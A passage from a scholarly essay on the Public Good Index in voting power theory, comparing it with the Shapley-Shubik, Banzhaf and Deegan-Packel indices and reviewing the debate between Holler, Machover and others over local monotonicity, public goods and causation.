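- Dominance: if one party can replace another in every winning coalition without making it lose, its score must be at least as high.
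- Transfer: a party must not gain power by giving some of its votes to another party. (This has nothing to do with Dubey's transfer axiom.)
- Bloc: if a party merges with another that is not a dummy, the merged party must have more power than the first party had alone.

Dominance implies local monotonicity, because a party with more votes can always replace one with fewer. It also makes sense for rules that no weights can describe. The four indices compare as follows:

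| Requirement | Shapley-Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Deegan-Packel | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dominance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Transfer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bloc | Yes | No | No | No |

The five-party parliament also shows how the PGI violates the transfer requirement. If party 2 gives five of its 20 seats to party 1, the parliament becomes [51; 40, 15, 15, 15, 15]. This is an apex game, in which party 1 wins with any one partner. Party 2's PGI rises from 13.3 to 16.7 percent, while its Shapley-Shubik index falls from 20 to 10 percent.

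The PGI can violate the bloc requirement when two shareholders merge. Suppose one shareholder in a company owns ten of the 15 shares, five others own one each, and a decision needs 12. The large shareholder needs any two of the others, so each small shareholder belongs to four of the ten minimal winning coalitions and has a PGI of 4/30, or 13.3 percent. If two small shareholders merge, they can reach 12 shares with the large one alone, so the merged shareholder belongs to only one minimal winning coalition. Its PGI is 1/11, or 9.1 percent, which is lower than either had before. Its Shapley-Shubik index is 15 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for each of the two before the merger.

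The normalised Banzhaf index fails for a different reason. In [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1], the largest party has 17 of the 36 swings, or 47.2 percent. If it gives one vote to a newcomer that had none, the rule becomes [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], and its share rises to 33/69, or 47.8 percent. The reverse change violates the bloc requirement, because the six-vote party lowers its share by absorbing a one-vote party. If every other party is equally likely to vote yes or no, giving the vote away reduces the largest party's chance of being critical from 34/64 to 33/64. Its normalised score rises only because the index divides by the total number of swings, which also changes. The Banzhaf measure before normalisation meets all four requirements.

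### The charge of pathology

Felsenthal and Machover (1995) argue in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power* that most of the known paradoxes of voting power are barely paradoxical, except for failures of local monotonicity, transfer and bloc, which they call crippling. They defend local monotonicity on the grounds that a larger party can contribute at least as much to passing a bill as a smaller one can. In a 1998 book, they describe any a priori measure that violates local monotonicity as pathological and write that the case for dominance is "so strong that it hardly needs spelling out".

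Braham and Steffen (2002) illustrate this view in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power* with an analogy from Brian Barry. If a thermometer held in a flame does not show a higher temperature, we conclude that it is broken, not that we have discovered something new about heat.

Suppose party 2 imitates a smaller party by having five of its 20 members always stay at home. The parliament is then [51; 35, 15, 15, 15, 15], where party 1 needs any two of the other parties to win, and those four can also win together. Party 2 now belongs to four of the seven minimal winning coalitions, and its PGI rises from 13.3 to 18.2 percent. Since a party with 20 seats can always act like one with 15, the extra seats cannot reduce what it is able to do.

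Holler and Napel call it misleading to argue that a party in this position would rationally give up some of its resources, because none of the established indices assumes that parties rationally pursue particular preferences. This does not answer the objection, which is about what a party can do, not what it would choose to do. A better defence would be that party 2 cannot convince the others that its five members will stay at home for good. Size could then be a real disadvantage in negotiations, but showing this would require a model of bargaining, which the PGI does not include.

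Holler also questions judging a power index by comparing it with vote shares, since researchers developed these indices because vote shares are a poor guide to power. He concedes that our intuition supports local monotonicity, but argues that we would hardly need the indices if we could trust our intuition. Holler and Napel add that anyone who insists that power follow votes could use the votes themselves, or the smallest whole-number weights, as the measure.

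But local monotonicity requires only that a party with more seats not have less power than a party with fewer. It allows parties with 45, 35 and 20 seats to have equal power, and it allows a party with seats to have no power. Dominance depends only on the list of winning coalitions, not on votes. Party 2 can replace party 3 in every winning coalition, while party 3 cannot replace party 2 in {1,2}. The poor match between votes and power is therefore no reason to reject either requirement.

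### Monotonicity as a property of some games

Holler and Napel mainly reply that local monotonicity is a property that only some voting games have, not part of what power means. If an index can never score a larger party below a smaller one, the designers of a voting body cannot use it to check whether power in that body follows votes. Holler and Napel also consider the five-party parliament unstable, because party 2 might try to form a bloc with another party.

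This last point has little numerical support. If party 2 joined with party 3, the parliament would be [51; 35, 35, 15, 15], and each of the four players would have a PGI of 25 percent. Separately, the two parties have a combined 33.3 percent, so no division of the merged party's 25 percent could leave both better off. On the Shapley-Shubik index, which shows no reversal, their joint score would rise slightly, from 31.7 to 33.3 percent.

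The argument about design has a bigger gap, because a reversal on the PGI helps a designer only if the smaller party really is more powerful, which is the point in dispute. In a related case, Holler and Napel note that comparing how often different indices show a paradox becomes circular if the only evidence about power comes from the indices themselves.

Well-regarded indices also lose local monotonicity when they take account of more than votes. José María Alonso-Meijide and Carlos Bowles studied the International Monetary Fund, which then had 184 member countries in 24 groups, each with one director. They calculated each country's power from its position within its group and its group's position on the board. When they put the European Union in a single group and assumed an 85 percent majority, an extension of the Banzhaf index reversed the order of some countries, including Belgium and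 India. An extension of the Shapley-Shubik index was also not monotonic. Another version of the Shapley-Shubik index, which places parties in a policy space, gives a central party more power than a somewhat larger one at the edge because the central party is pivotal more often.

Braham and Steffen examine a similar case, a hypothetical bank committee with the rule [51; 30, 26, 16, 12, 9, 7], in which some members are responsible for expanding credit and others for limiting risk. Members 2, 3 and 4 apply the same standard to every proposal, members 5 and 6 apply the opposite standard, and member 1 votes independently. Member 2 then has a 47 percent chance of being critical, compared with 40 percent for member 1, who has more votes and more swings. Member 2 gains because it is critical in the coalition {2,3,4}, which forms about ten times as often as many other coalitions.

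Braham and Steffen conclude that both sides of the dispute focus too narrowly on votes. A member's position in an organisation is also a resource, and they expect that power would rise with resources if both were counted, though they don't work out how to count them. This is a plausible account of the bank and the Monetary Fund, but it doesn't explain the PGI's reversal in the five-party parliament, where party 2 differs from party 3 only in having more seats. Braham and Steffen trace the PGI's reversals to a separate cause: many small parties can crowd out a large one by offering more ways to form a minimal winning coalition.

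### When size is a liability

Holler also gives a reason other parties might avoid a large partner. In the parliament [51; 45, 20, 20, 15], suppose parties 2 and 3, with 40 seats between them, have agreed to work together. Either of the other parties could give them a majority. If party 1 joins, neither party 2 nor party 3 is critical, because party 1 needs only one of them for a majority. If party 4 joins, all three are critical. Parties 2 and 3 may therefore prefer the smallest party. In his 2019 article, Holler asks whether a larger party is as welcome in a coalition as a smaller one.

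However, the PGI does not rank a larger party below a smaller one in this parliament. Party 1 belongs to three minimal winning coalitions, one with each of the other parties, and every other party belongs to two. Parties 2 and 3 may not want party 1 to join them as a pair, but party 1 can offer either of them a majority without the other.

Brams and Fishburn (1995), in *When is Size a Liability?*, study this possibility more systematically. They start from Riker's principle that only minimal winning coalitions form. If all such coalitions can form, lighter parties tend to have less bargaining power, although they sometimes have more. If only those with the smallest total weight form, lighter parties tend to have more power. In Holler's four-party example, the lightest winning coalition is {2,3,4}, with 55 seats, so the largest party would be left out.

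A year later, Brams and Fishburn (1996), in *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games*, identified all possible sets of minimal and lightest winning coalitions for up to six parties and applied more refined measures of power. They found that the negative relationship between weight and power under the lightest coalitions was weaker than before, and that a party's weight made little difference to whether it was included.

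Their mechanism also cannot explain the standard example of a PGI reversal. In the five-party parliament, the lightest winning coalition is {1,2}, with 55 seats, while every other minimal winning coalition has 65. If only the lightest coalition formed, party 2 would always govern and the small parties never would. Machover finds the 1995 arguments "quite unpersuasive". He considers reversals unacceptable whether an index is meant to measure influence (I-power) or the expected share of a prize (P-power), while Holler thinks they might be a fault only in a measure of P-power.

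### The paradox of redistribution

Defenders of the PGI point out that the Shapley-Shubik index also produces surprises. In 1978 Fischer and Schotter described what they called the paradox of redistribution, which Holler and Napel illustrate with the rule [70; 55, 35, 10]. Parties 1 and 2 must agree to every decision and party 3 is a dummy, so the first two have half the power each. If the votes change to 50, 25 and 25, party 1 can win with either of the others, and neither can win without it. Party 1 has lost five votes, but its score rises from 1/2 to 2/3 on the Shapley-Shubik index and to 3/5 on the normalised Banzhaf index. (Its PGI stays at 1/2.)

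Such cases are easy to construct. Fischer and Schotter proved that with seven voters, any distribution of votes can be changed in a way that produces the paradox on the Shapley-Shubik index. For the Banzhaf index, six voters are enough, or four under simple majority rule. Holler and Napel take this as a sign that power depends on everyone's resources, not just a party's own, so a party can gain votes without gaining power.

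Machover calls the comparison a "red herring". He thinks the paradox of redistribution surprises only inexperienced observers, and that any decent measure should show it. In the example, party 1 lost five votes but party 2 lost ten, and party 1 gained power because it no longer depended on party 2. A reversal on the PGI is between two parties under the same rule and with the same rivals, so a change in other parties' seats can't explain it. Violations of the transfer requirement also differ from the paradox, because the party that gains power is the only one that gave up votes.

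Felsenthal and Machover make the same distinction with the paradox of new members. In [51; 30, 30, 30, 10], the fourth party is a dummy. If a fifth party enters with half of all the votes, the other parties' shares are halved, giving [51; 15, 15, 15, 5, 50]. The fourth party now has only 5 percent of the votes, but it can form a majority with the newcomer. Felsenthal and Machover insist that any reasonable index must show this gain. Holler and Napel reply that the newcomer could have been present from the start with no votes, which makes the example a case of redistribution. This is correct, but it does not narrow the disagreement, because Felsenthal and Machover accept both paradoxes.

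Machover acknowledges the Shapley-Shubik index's "flagrant violation" of the added blocker postulate, which says that adding a party with a veto should leave the relative power of the existing parties unchanged. If the minimal winning coalitions are {1,2} and {1,3}, party 1 has four times the Shapley-Shubik score of party 2. Adding a fourth party with a veto raises that ratio to five. The PGI satisfies the postulate because the new party joins every minimal winning coalition, so each existing party still belongs to the same number of them.

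### When reversals cannot occur

The PGI keeps parties in order of size when all minimal winning coalitions have the same number of members. Freixas and Kurz prove this by replacing a smaller party with a larger one. Suppose that every minimal winning coalition has three members. If a larger party replaces a smaller one in such a coalition, the new coalition also wins. It is also minimal, because if one member were surplus, the other two could win without it. Each minimal winning coalition that includes the smaller party therefore corresponds to a different one that includes the larger party, so the larger party belongs to at least as many.

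A weaker condition also rules out reversals. It uses a running count of each party's memberships in minimal winning coalitions, starting with the smallest coalitions and adding the next size at each stage. For any two parties, the same one must be ahead or level at every stage. The five-party parliament fails this condition because party 2 leads party 3 by one to nil after the coalitions of two but trails by one to two after the coalitions of three.

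Holler, Ono and Steffen (2001), in *Constrained Monotonicity and the Measurement of Power*, looked for other conditions that prevent reversals, in the form of limits on the number of non-dummy parties and on the distribution of votes. Holler and Napel report from this work that reversals cannot occur with four or fewer such parties. This needs a further condition, because a reversal occurs with four parties in [2; 2, 1, 1, 1], where the largest party can win alone and any two of the others can win together. The largest party belongs to one minimal winning coalition and each of the others to two, so it scores 1/7 and they score 2/7 each.

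The claim holds if a coalition and the parties outside it can never both win, as under majority rule. Without this condition, reversals are impossible only with three or fewer parties. If deadlock is also impossible, so that exactly one side wins every vote, the limit rises to five parties. Holler hypothesized this last result in 2011 and wondered whether it might hold for more parties, but it fails with six. The parliament [7; 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1] has 13 seats and no ties, but the largest party belongs to three minimal winning coalitions and each three-seat party belongs to four. The PGI is therefore 17.6 percent for the largest party and 23.5 percent for each three-seat party, while the Shapley-Shubik index is 36.7 and 26.7 percent, respectively.

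### Do reversals work as a warning?

These limits matter for Holler's suggestion that the PGI can serve as an indicator, like a red light on a machine, even if one doubts it as a measure. On his account, a reversal points to a rule that can end in deadlock or let two opposed coalitions both win. The five-party parliament fits this account because it can split 50 to 50. But the six-party parliament and Braham and Steffen's committee have neither defect and still produce reversals. In the committee, the party with 26 votes has four memberships and the party with 16 has five. A unanimity rule can easily end in deadlock but never produces a reversal. Reversals are therefore an unreliable sign of these defects, and one can check for either defect directly by comparing each coalition with the parties outside it.

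Holler also suggests that a reversal may mean one has asked the wrong question. He imagines five people who decide whether to pollute a lake. Pollution happens if person 1 wants it or if at least three of the other four do. Although person 1 can cause it alone, the PGI assigns this person 1/13 of the power and each of the others 3/13. If one asks instead who can keep the lake clean, the minimal winning coalitions consist of person 1 and any two of the others, so person 1 scores 1/3 and each of the others 1/6. For both questions, the normalised Banzhaf index is 11/23 for person 1 and 3/23 for each of the others.

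The same thing happens in the five-party parliament. A bill needs 51 votes, so parties that together hold 50 seats can block it. The smallest blocking coalitions are {1,2}, party 1 with any one small party, and party 2 with any two small parties. Parties 1 and 2 each belong to four of these seven coalitions and each small party belongs to three, which gives parties 1 and 2 a PGI of 23.5 percent each and the small parties 17.6 percent each. The reversal disappears. The Shapley-Shubik scores stay at 45 percent for party 1, 20 percent for party 2 and 11.7 percent for each small party. Anyone who uses the PGI to describe a party's power in general would have to explain why it ranks party 2 weakest at passing bills but joint strongest at blocking them.

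Kurz partly agrees that reversals may be useful for picking out special games, but he has "not seen any convincing explanation of what is detected". Reversals happen because a larger party makes its partners unnecessary, but nobody has shown that this corresponds to a weakness of the larger party that one could recognise without using the PGI.

Kurz nevertheless does not think that reversals disqualify the index. Indices built directly from the weights that can represent a game satisfy local monotonicity and the usual basic axioms, so in his view either they are reasonable too or the list of essential axioms is incomplete. Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano found that a large class of indices passes the usual monotonicity tests. An even larger class, which measures how often a voter agrees with the result whether or not the voter helped bring it about, also passes. Passing the tests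 is therefore weak evidence that an index measures power, although this does not excuse an index that fails them.

### The price of removing reversals

Freixas and Kurz ask how much of the Banzhaf measure one must add to the PGI to get rid of reversals. They mix the raw counts, so that a party's score is

a × swings + (1 − a) × memberships in minimal winning coalitions

where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 1 the score is the raw Banzhaf count, which is locally monotonic, and with a = 0 it is the raw PGI count. The price of local monotonicity is the smallest a that prevents reversals in every game of a given kind, and at any higher a there are none either.

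In the five-party parliament, party 2 has five swings and two memberships, and each small party has three of both. Party 2 is not behind if

5a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 3a + 3(1 − a)

The left side is 2 + 3a and the right side is always 3, so a must be at least 1/3. When a is 1/3, party 2 and the small parties each score 3, and party 1 scores 19/3. Party 1 therefore has 34.5 percent of the total score, and each of the others has 16.4 percent. Swings make up 45 percent of the total, despite having a weight of only 1/3, because there are more swings than memberships.

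The weight on swings, a, must be higher in the ten-party parliament with seats of 9, 8, 8 and seven ones. The largest party has 257 swings and two memberships, while each eight-seat party has 255 swings and eight memberships. The largest party scores at least as high as an eight-seat party only if 2a ≥ 6(1 − a), so a must be at least 3/4.

Parliaments of this form give a lower limit for any number of parties, n. To find out whether some other game needs an even higher a, Freixas and Kurz described all possible games by equations and inequalities and had a computer search for the worst reversal. Listing the games one by one would not have worked beyond nine parties, because there are too many. The search found nothing worse for up to ten parties, or up to 11 for rules under which exactly one side always wins:

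| Rules | Smallest weight on swings | With 5 parties | With 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weighted games | (n − 3)/(n − 1) | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| Opposed coalitions cannot both win | (n − 4)/(n − 2) | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Exactly one side always wins | (n − 5)/(n − 1) | 0 | 5/9 |

Each formula applies where it gives a positive value, and with fewer parties the amount needed is zero. For larger numbers of parties, the formulas are proven lower limits, and Freixas and Kurz conjecture that the first is exact for any number of parties. The five-party parliament needs exactly 1/3, which is the most that any five-party game can need if opposed coalitions cannot both win.

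All three formulas approach 1 as the number of parties grows, so the only fixed mixture that works for legislatures of every size is the Banzhaf count itself. Freixas and Kurz still recommend the mixtures for dividing the benefits of a public good, because they favour weaker members more than the Banzhaf count does and never rank a larger party below a smaller one. The Deegan-Packel index needs a smaller adjustment to remove reversals. When its raw scores are mixed with those of the Johnston index, the Johnston scores need a weight of only 1/9 in the five-party parliament. Across all weighted games, the required weight is 1/8 with five parties and 2/5 with eight.

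## Is the prize of winning divided or shared by all?

Holler concedes that ranking a larger party below a smaller one could be a fault in an index of how parties divide a prize. He denies that the PGI is such an index, because he treats the prize as a policy, which coalition members do not have to divide.

### Holler's argument

The idea comes from Brian Barry, the political theorist who distinguished power from luck. In a 1980 article that Holler quotes, Barry complained that dividing up a coalition's value "violates the first principle of political analysis". He regarded every policy as a good or a harm that people share, whether or not they helped to pass it. If a parliament brings back the death penalty, for example, that pleases the people who favour it and displeases those who don't. A tax break helps or hurts people according to their situation, not their vote.

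For economists, a pure public good has two properties: one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else, and there is no way to shut anyone out. Holler's argument then runs as follows:

1. Legislatures often decide on policies, and a policy is a public good.
2. A winning coalition therefore has nothing to divide, and each member gets the whole benefit.
3. A surplus member gets the same benefit although the coalition does not need its vote, so it can ride free on the others.
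4. Power means contributing to the result, and a coalition with surplus members contains at least one party that contributes nothing.
5. A measure of power should therefore count only minimal winning coalitions, and give every member of each a full point.

In the parliament [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], suppose that parties 1, 3, 4 and 5, with 80 seats in total, support an unpopular but useful bill. Party 5 could vote no to avoid its voters' anger and still benefit from the law, because the other three have enough seats, 65, to pass it. Party 3 or party 4 could do the same, but if two of these three small parties vote no, the bill falls one seat short. In the coalition {1,3,4}, no party can free-ride in this way, because the bill fails if any of them leaves. A winning coalition is minimal exactly when no single member can free-ride.

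Holler accepts that coalitions larger than minimal winning coalitions can form, as Holler and Napel make explicit. He attributes them to luck, shared preferences or tradition, and argues that they provide no information about power.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the fourth step to the fifth. In {1,2,3}, party 3 is a free rider, but parties 1 and 2 are not, because the bill fails if either of them leaves. If free riders deserve no credit, it is enough to give party 3 none for this coalition. The normalised Banzhaf index already does that, while still crediting parties 1 and 2. The PGI excludes the whole coalition, so parties 1 and 2 lose credit because party 3 agreed with them. Holler needs a further reason for this, and his dispute with his critics is mostly about whether he has one.

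### Influence over a bill and shares of a prize

Whether he has one depends partly on whether voting power means I-power (influence over whether a bill passes) or P-power (an expected share of a prize that the winners divide). Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, explain how much else changes with the choice between them:

| | I-power | P-power |
|---|---|---|
| What voters want | A particular policy | A large share of the prize |
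| How they vote | On the merits of the bill | According to the deal they have made |
| Bargaining before the vote | Unnecessary | Essential, with binding agreements |
| Secret ballots | Make no difference | Rule the notion out, as nobody can check who kept the deal |
| What winning produces | A public good or bad that affects everyone | A private good for the winners |
| Absolute amounts of power | Meaningful, as probabilities | Meaningless, as only shares exist |

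Machover illustrates the last row by comparing two committees of seven equal members, one deciding unanimously and the other by simple majority. Every member has a seventh of the power in both. Under unanimity, a member can change the result only when the other six all vote yes, which is one case in 64. Under majority rule, a member can change it whenever the others split three to three, which is 20 cases in 64. If members vote independently and at random, each member of the second committee has twenty times as much influence. Shares of a prize cannot show this difference, because the voting rule does not fix the size of the prize.

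Lionel Penrose's measure of I-power also corrects for luck, but without excluding any coalition from the count. He began with how often a voter is on the winning side. In the Council of the European Economic Community of 1958, the six members could split between yes and no in 64 ways. France was on the winning side in 42 of them, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32. But Luxembourg was a dummy, so its success in half of all votes was luck. Penrose therefore took the excess over one half and doubled it, which gives 5/16 for France, 3/16 for Belgium and zero for Luxembourg. These numbers are also the chances that each country's vote decides the result.

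A voter's influence can even have a price without being a share of anything. Suppose an investor will gain £1 million if the Council passes a bill and lose £1 million if it doesn't, and knows nothing about how the members will vote. Control of France's vote is worth 5/16 of £1 million, or £312,500, to this investor, while control of Luxembourg's is worth nothing.

Felsenthal and Machover place the Penrose measure and the Banzhaf index derived from it under I-power, and the Shapley-Shubik and Deegan-Packel indices under P-power. They call the Johnston index and the PGI hybrids, and think neither has a coherent justification. The Johnston index is based on swings, which concern influence, but splits each coalition's point as if it were a prize. The PGI is based on the Deegan-Packel index, which concerns a prize, but does not split the point because the prize is a public good.

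Felsenthal and Machover think the Shapley-Shubik index is the best candidate for measuring P-power, but they doubt that the notion of P-power is coherent. If it is not, they would reject the index as a measure of any kind of a priori voting power.

They do not dispute Holler's first step, since under I-power they too treat the result of a vote as a public good. The American sociologist James Coleman had made the same point against Shapley and Shubik in 1971. He argued that a legislature usually controls an action with its own consequences, which the winners cannot divide among themselves as they like. He allowed for exceptions such as a party convention that nominates a candidate, because the winning candidate has spoils to distribute among the delegations that helped.

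Barry supplied the public good premise, but his own conclusion is a problem for Holler. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes Barry's definition of power as a person's ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction the person desires. Barry turned this into a measure of decisiveness, which Machover identifies as half the Penrose measure. Barry didn't notice this, and dismissed the Banzhaf index as a "gimmick". His measure counts every case in which a voter is critical, including those in coalitions with surplus members, so the public good premise alone does not lead to the PGI.

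### What is there to bargain over?

Machover wrote his critique in response to a 1999 article by Holler and Mika Widgrén. He finds five claims in the story behind the PGI: passing a bill produces a public good; the good is worth the same to everyone who uses it; forming a coalition costs nothing; one member's enjoyment of the good does not reduce another's; and only the members of a minimal winning coalition may enjoy it, which keeps free riders out.

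Machover mildly doubts the second claim, because the value of a public good normally depends on a person's circumstances and preferences. Barry's examples support him. If the death penalty returns, its supporters gain and its opponents lose, regardless of how anyone voted. Machover is still willing to accept the claim as a simplification for an observer who knows nothing about the voters.

Machover's main objection is that the other four claims contradict one another. A free rider enjoys a benefit without bearing a share of the cost. If there is no cost, and if enjoyment by one more party takes nothing from the rest, there is no free riding to prevent, and the members of a coalition would have no motive for excluding anyone. Machover writes that game theory assumes players are selfish, but not that they engage in "wanton gratuitous vindictiveness".

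When the prize is fixed and must be divided, however, three parties that can win without a fourth have good reason to promise it nothing, because that leaves more for them. The fourth party then has no reason to vote for the bill. This argument for counting only minimal winning coalitions, as the Deegan-Packel index does, is at least initially plausible. Holler keeps that restriction but drops the assumption of a divisible prize that motivated it.

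Machover argues that attributing larger coalitions to luck does not justify counting only minimal ones. If the parties have struck a binding deal before the vote, luck plays no further part. If a surplus member can gain something from such a deal, there is no reason to count only minimal coalitions. If surplus members never gain anything, none of them votes yes, and a larger coalition cannot form even by luck. Without a deal, each party votes on the merits of the bill and may end up in a larger majority by chance. But that situation involves I-power, where nobody selects coalition partners and minimal coalitions have no special status.

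Machover adds an example with four voters, a, b, c and d, and the rule [4; 3, 2, 1, 1]. The coalition {a,b,c} has six votes and wins. It is not minimal, because a can win with either b or c alone. Holler and Widgrén seem to imply that when a larger coalition wins, the result is the same as if a minimal winning coalition inside it had formed. But {a,b,c} contains two, {a,b} and {a,c}, and Machover asks which of them is allowed to enjoy the "public" good. Even if everybody may enjoy it, Holler assumes that different minimal winning coalitions bring about different policies, so it is still unclear which of the two policies {a,b,c} adopts.

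Haradau and Napel's version of Holler's argument drops the claim that forming a coalition has no downside, which makes free riding meaningful again. Machover anticipated this move and thinks it creates another problem. The PGI treats all minimal winning coalitions as equally likely, although one may consist of a few large voters and another of very many small ones. He finds this problematic even if forming a coalition has no downside, and "very questionable indeed" if it has one, since a deal among many parties is presumably harder to arrange than a deal between two. In an apex game with ten parties, the PGI gives the coalition of all nine small parties the same weight as a coalition of the large party and one small one.

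A better answer to Machover's question about what the parties could bargain over is the content of the policy. He assumes a finished bill that parties can only accept or reject. Coalition partners usually write the bill together, and every additional partner wants changes. Parties 1 and 2 might leave out party 3 to avoid making concessions to it, even if they don't mind it enjoying the result. This would give them a reason to prefer minimal coalitions even though policy is a public good, and it fits Holler's assumption that different coalitions produce different policies.

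But this account undermines the other half of the PGI, the full point for every member. If the partners negotiate over content, the policy will suit some of them better than others. A party that can easily find another partner should be able to insist on more of what it wants, and in the ten-party apex game the large party has nine possible partners. Equal credit for both members of a pair is therefore hard to defend, even though they aren't dividing a sum of money.

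### Is the PGI a measure of influence?

In his 2019 article, Holler replies that his critics have judged the PGI by the wrong standard. In 2016, Felsenthal had listed six requirements for a reasonable index of P-power and found that the PGI violates four. Holler agrees that the PGI should be removed from the list of P-power indices, but says it never belonged there. He argues that if the prize is a policy, nothing in the model supports dividing it into shares, so the PGI should count as a measure of influence. He adds that Felsenthal and Machover are inconsistent, because they describe Luther Martin's eighteenth-century method as an attempt to measure I-power and also say that it is closest to the PGI.

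This last charge is weak because someone can set out to measure influence and choose an unsuitable formula, and Felsenthal and Machover call Martin's method unsystematic and somewhat crude. Machover's classification depends on which notion of power could justify counting only minimal coalitions, and he thinks only bargaining over a prize could. He saw further evidence in Holler and Widgrén's reluctance to consider rules under which two opposed coalitions can both win. Such rules make no sense if the winners collect a single prize, but they pose no problem for I-power. Holler's later example of the polluted lake uses such a rule, so the earlier reluctance is no longer strong evidence.

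Holler relies on the Czech economist František Turnovec for the more general point that a formula alone does not determine how an index should be interpreted. *I-Power and P-Power*, by Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, shows that the two best-known indices can each be interpreted as measuring either influence (I-power) or a share of a prize (P-power). The Shapley-Shubik index can be described without a prize, as the probability that a party is pivotal when every order of support for a bill is equally likely. The Banzhaf index, which supposedly concerns only influence, can also serve as a rule for dividing what a group earns. Because both are weighted sums of what a player adds to each coalition and differ only in the weights, Turnovec and colleagues conclude that if one expresses P-power, so does the other.

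Turnovec and colleagues also question Felsenthal and Machover's reliance on absolute power. In [9; 6, 4, 1, 1, 1], the largest party has nine of the 19 swings. If it always withholds one of its six votes, it has eight of 16 swings. Its share rises from 47 to 50 percent, although its chance of being critical falls from 9/16 to 8/16. The cause is again the change in the total number of swings. Turnovec and colleagues ask what that total represents, and doubt that anybody knows what the power of a whole committee is. They suggest it may simply be the authority to decide, which stays the same however the votes are distributed.

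Holler had found a similar double meaning in his own index, the PGI. *Two Stories, One Power Index* (Holler 1998) shows that the PGI has the same mathematical properties as the member bargaining power measure, an index about bargaining over shares of a coalition's value. The same numbers can therefore come from a story about a private good or a public one.

Turnovec's argument refutes the claim that an index must concern shares because it came from the theory of dividing prizes, but it does not show that every formula is a good measure under either reading. Machover requires that the underlying idea of power be coherent and that the formula behave sensibly as a measure of that idea. Turnovec and colleagues do not test the PGI against either requirement. If Holler wants the influence reading, the PGI has to behave sensibly as a measure of influence.

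The reclassification solves two of the problems in Machover's critique. Holler now accepts that people outside the coalition also enjoy the policy, by luck, or suffer from it, as criminals do when a government hires more police. This removes the contradictory claim that only members may enjoy a public good. Equal likelihood also becomes easier to defend. If each of the five parties in [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] tosses a coin to decide its vote, all 32 ways of voting are equally likely, so the yes side is as likely to be {1,2} as {2,3,4,5}.

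However, the same coin tosses make the restriction to minimal coalitions look arbitrary. A bill passes in 13 of the 32 cases, and in eight of these the yes side has a surplus member. Party 1 could reverse the result in seven of those eight cases, and party 2 could in three. The PGI leaves these cases out, although they count as influence by any ordinary definition, including Barry's. Holler's argument that the parties would have expelled the surplus members does not apply here, because parties that vote on the merits of a bill do not choose who else votes yes.

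One can also test the raw count of minimal winning coalitions as an absolute measure of influence. It works well in Machover's committees of seven, where each member belongs to one minimal winning coalition under unanimity and 20 under majority rule, matching the member's number of swings in both cases. It fails when party 2 of the five-party parliament keeps five of its members at home. Party 2's count doubles, but its chance of deciding a vote, when the others toss coins, falls from 5/16 to 4/16. Giving up seats has not doubled the party's influence over bills. A change in the total cannot explain the doubling, because the raw count is not divided by the total.

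Reading the PGI as I-power therefore makes violations of local monotonicity harder to justify. Parties bargaining over a prize might conceivably prefer a small partner to a large one, but a simple vote on a finished bill does not depend on who wants whom as a partner. A larger party's extra seats can then only increase the number of cases in which it changes the result.

Holler replies that much evidence shows influence does not always rise with size, and cites his study of Finland. Between 1948 and 1978 the country had up to ten parties in parliament and a new government almost every year, and every party was in government at some point. But he grants in a footnote that this case may be about P-power. The president controlled most policy, so the governing parties may have been dividing the benefits of office, and policy may have been secondary for many of them. Finland is therefore poor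 evidence for the Public Good Index, whose main justification is that parties have no prize to divide.

### The argument from causation

Holler has another reason, based on causation, for counting only minimal winning coalitions. If power is the capacity to cause a result, a measure of power should count causes, and a well-known test of causation seems to pick out the members of minimal winning coalitions.

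The NESS test deals with results that have more causes than they need. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, imagine three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No walker's effort was sufficient alone, and none was necessary, because the other two could have lifted the trunk. The usual legal test, whether the result would have happened but for a person's action, therefore makes nobody a cause of the rescue. Legal theorists solve this by asking whether an action was a necessary element of some set of actions that was sufficient for the result. Any two walkers form a sufficient set in which both are necessary, so all three are causes.

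The test has a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires every element of the set to be necessary. In a vote, such a set is a minimal winning coalition, and counting how many of these coalitions each party belongs to gives the PGI. The weak version requires only the action in question to be necessary, even if other elements are not. In a vote, these cases are a party's swings, and counting them gives the normalised Banzhaf index.

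Braham and van Hees report that most writers use the strong version, and that they found little justification for it except that it seems sensible to leave out irrelevant events. But the weak test also leaves out an irrelevant event such as a child picking up twigs while the walkers lift the trunk, because no set of actions ever depends on the twigs.

The weak and strong versions of the NESS test always identify the same parties as causes. Suppose a party is critical to a winning coalition that has surplus members. If we remove surplus members one at a time until the coalition has none, the party stays, because no part of the coalition can win without it. The result is a minimal winning coalition that includes the party. The NESS test can therefore identify which parties are causes, but it can't show that the PGI is the right measure of how much each one contributed, because the right measure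 depends entirely on what one decides to count.

Braham and van Hees also apply the test to what actually happened, so the answer depends on who voted yes. In the five-party parliament, three different majorities give these causal shares, in percent:

| Parties voting yes | Count | Party 1 | Party 2 | Each 15-seat party voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Strong | 26.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| | Weak | 44 | 20 | 12 |
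| 1, 3, 4 and 5 | Strong | 33.3 | 0 | 22.2 |
| | Weak | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Strong | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| | Weak | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Only a unanimous vote produces the PGI and the Banzhaf index of the whole parliament. In the last case, party 3 voted for the bill but did not contribute to its passage. Braham and van Hees suggest that party 3 might still deserve blame if the bill does foreseeable harm. Its vote made no difference only because of how the others happened to vote. If party 4 had also voted in favour, party 3's vote would have been a cause.

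Braham and van Hees chose the weak count because of the five-person committee that Holler later turned into the lake example. When everyone votes yes, the strong count gives person 1, who can bring about the result alone, only a third of what each of the others gets. They object to this because person 1 can do anything the others can, and can do it without help. The weak count gives person 1 the largest share.

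Their reason is the dominance requirement in another form, so the argument from causation depends on the dispute about monotonicity and cannot settle it. Holler says as much when he describes the weak test as a response to irritating reversals. He is wrong, however, to object that the weak test ignores how far power depends on other people's resources, since the weak count would have given Luxembourg zero in 1958 because of how many votes the other states had.

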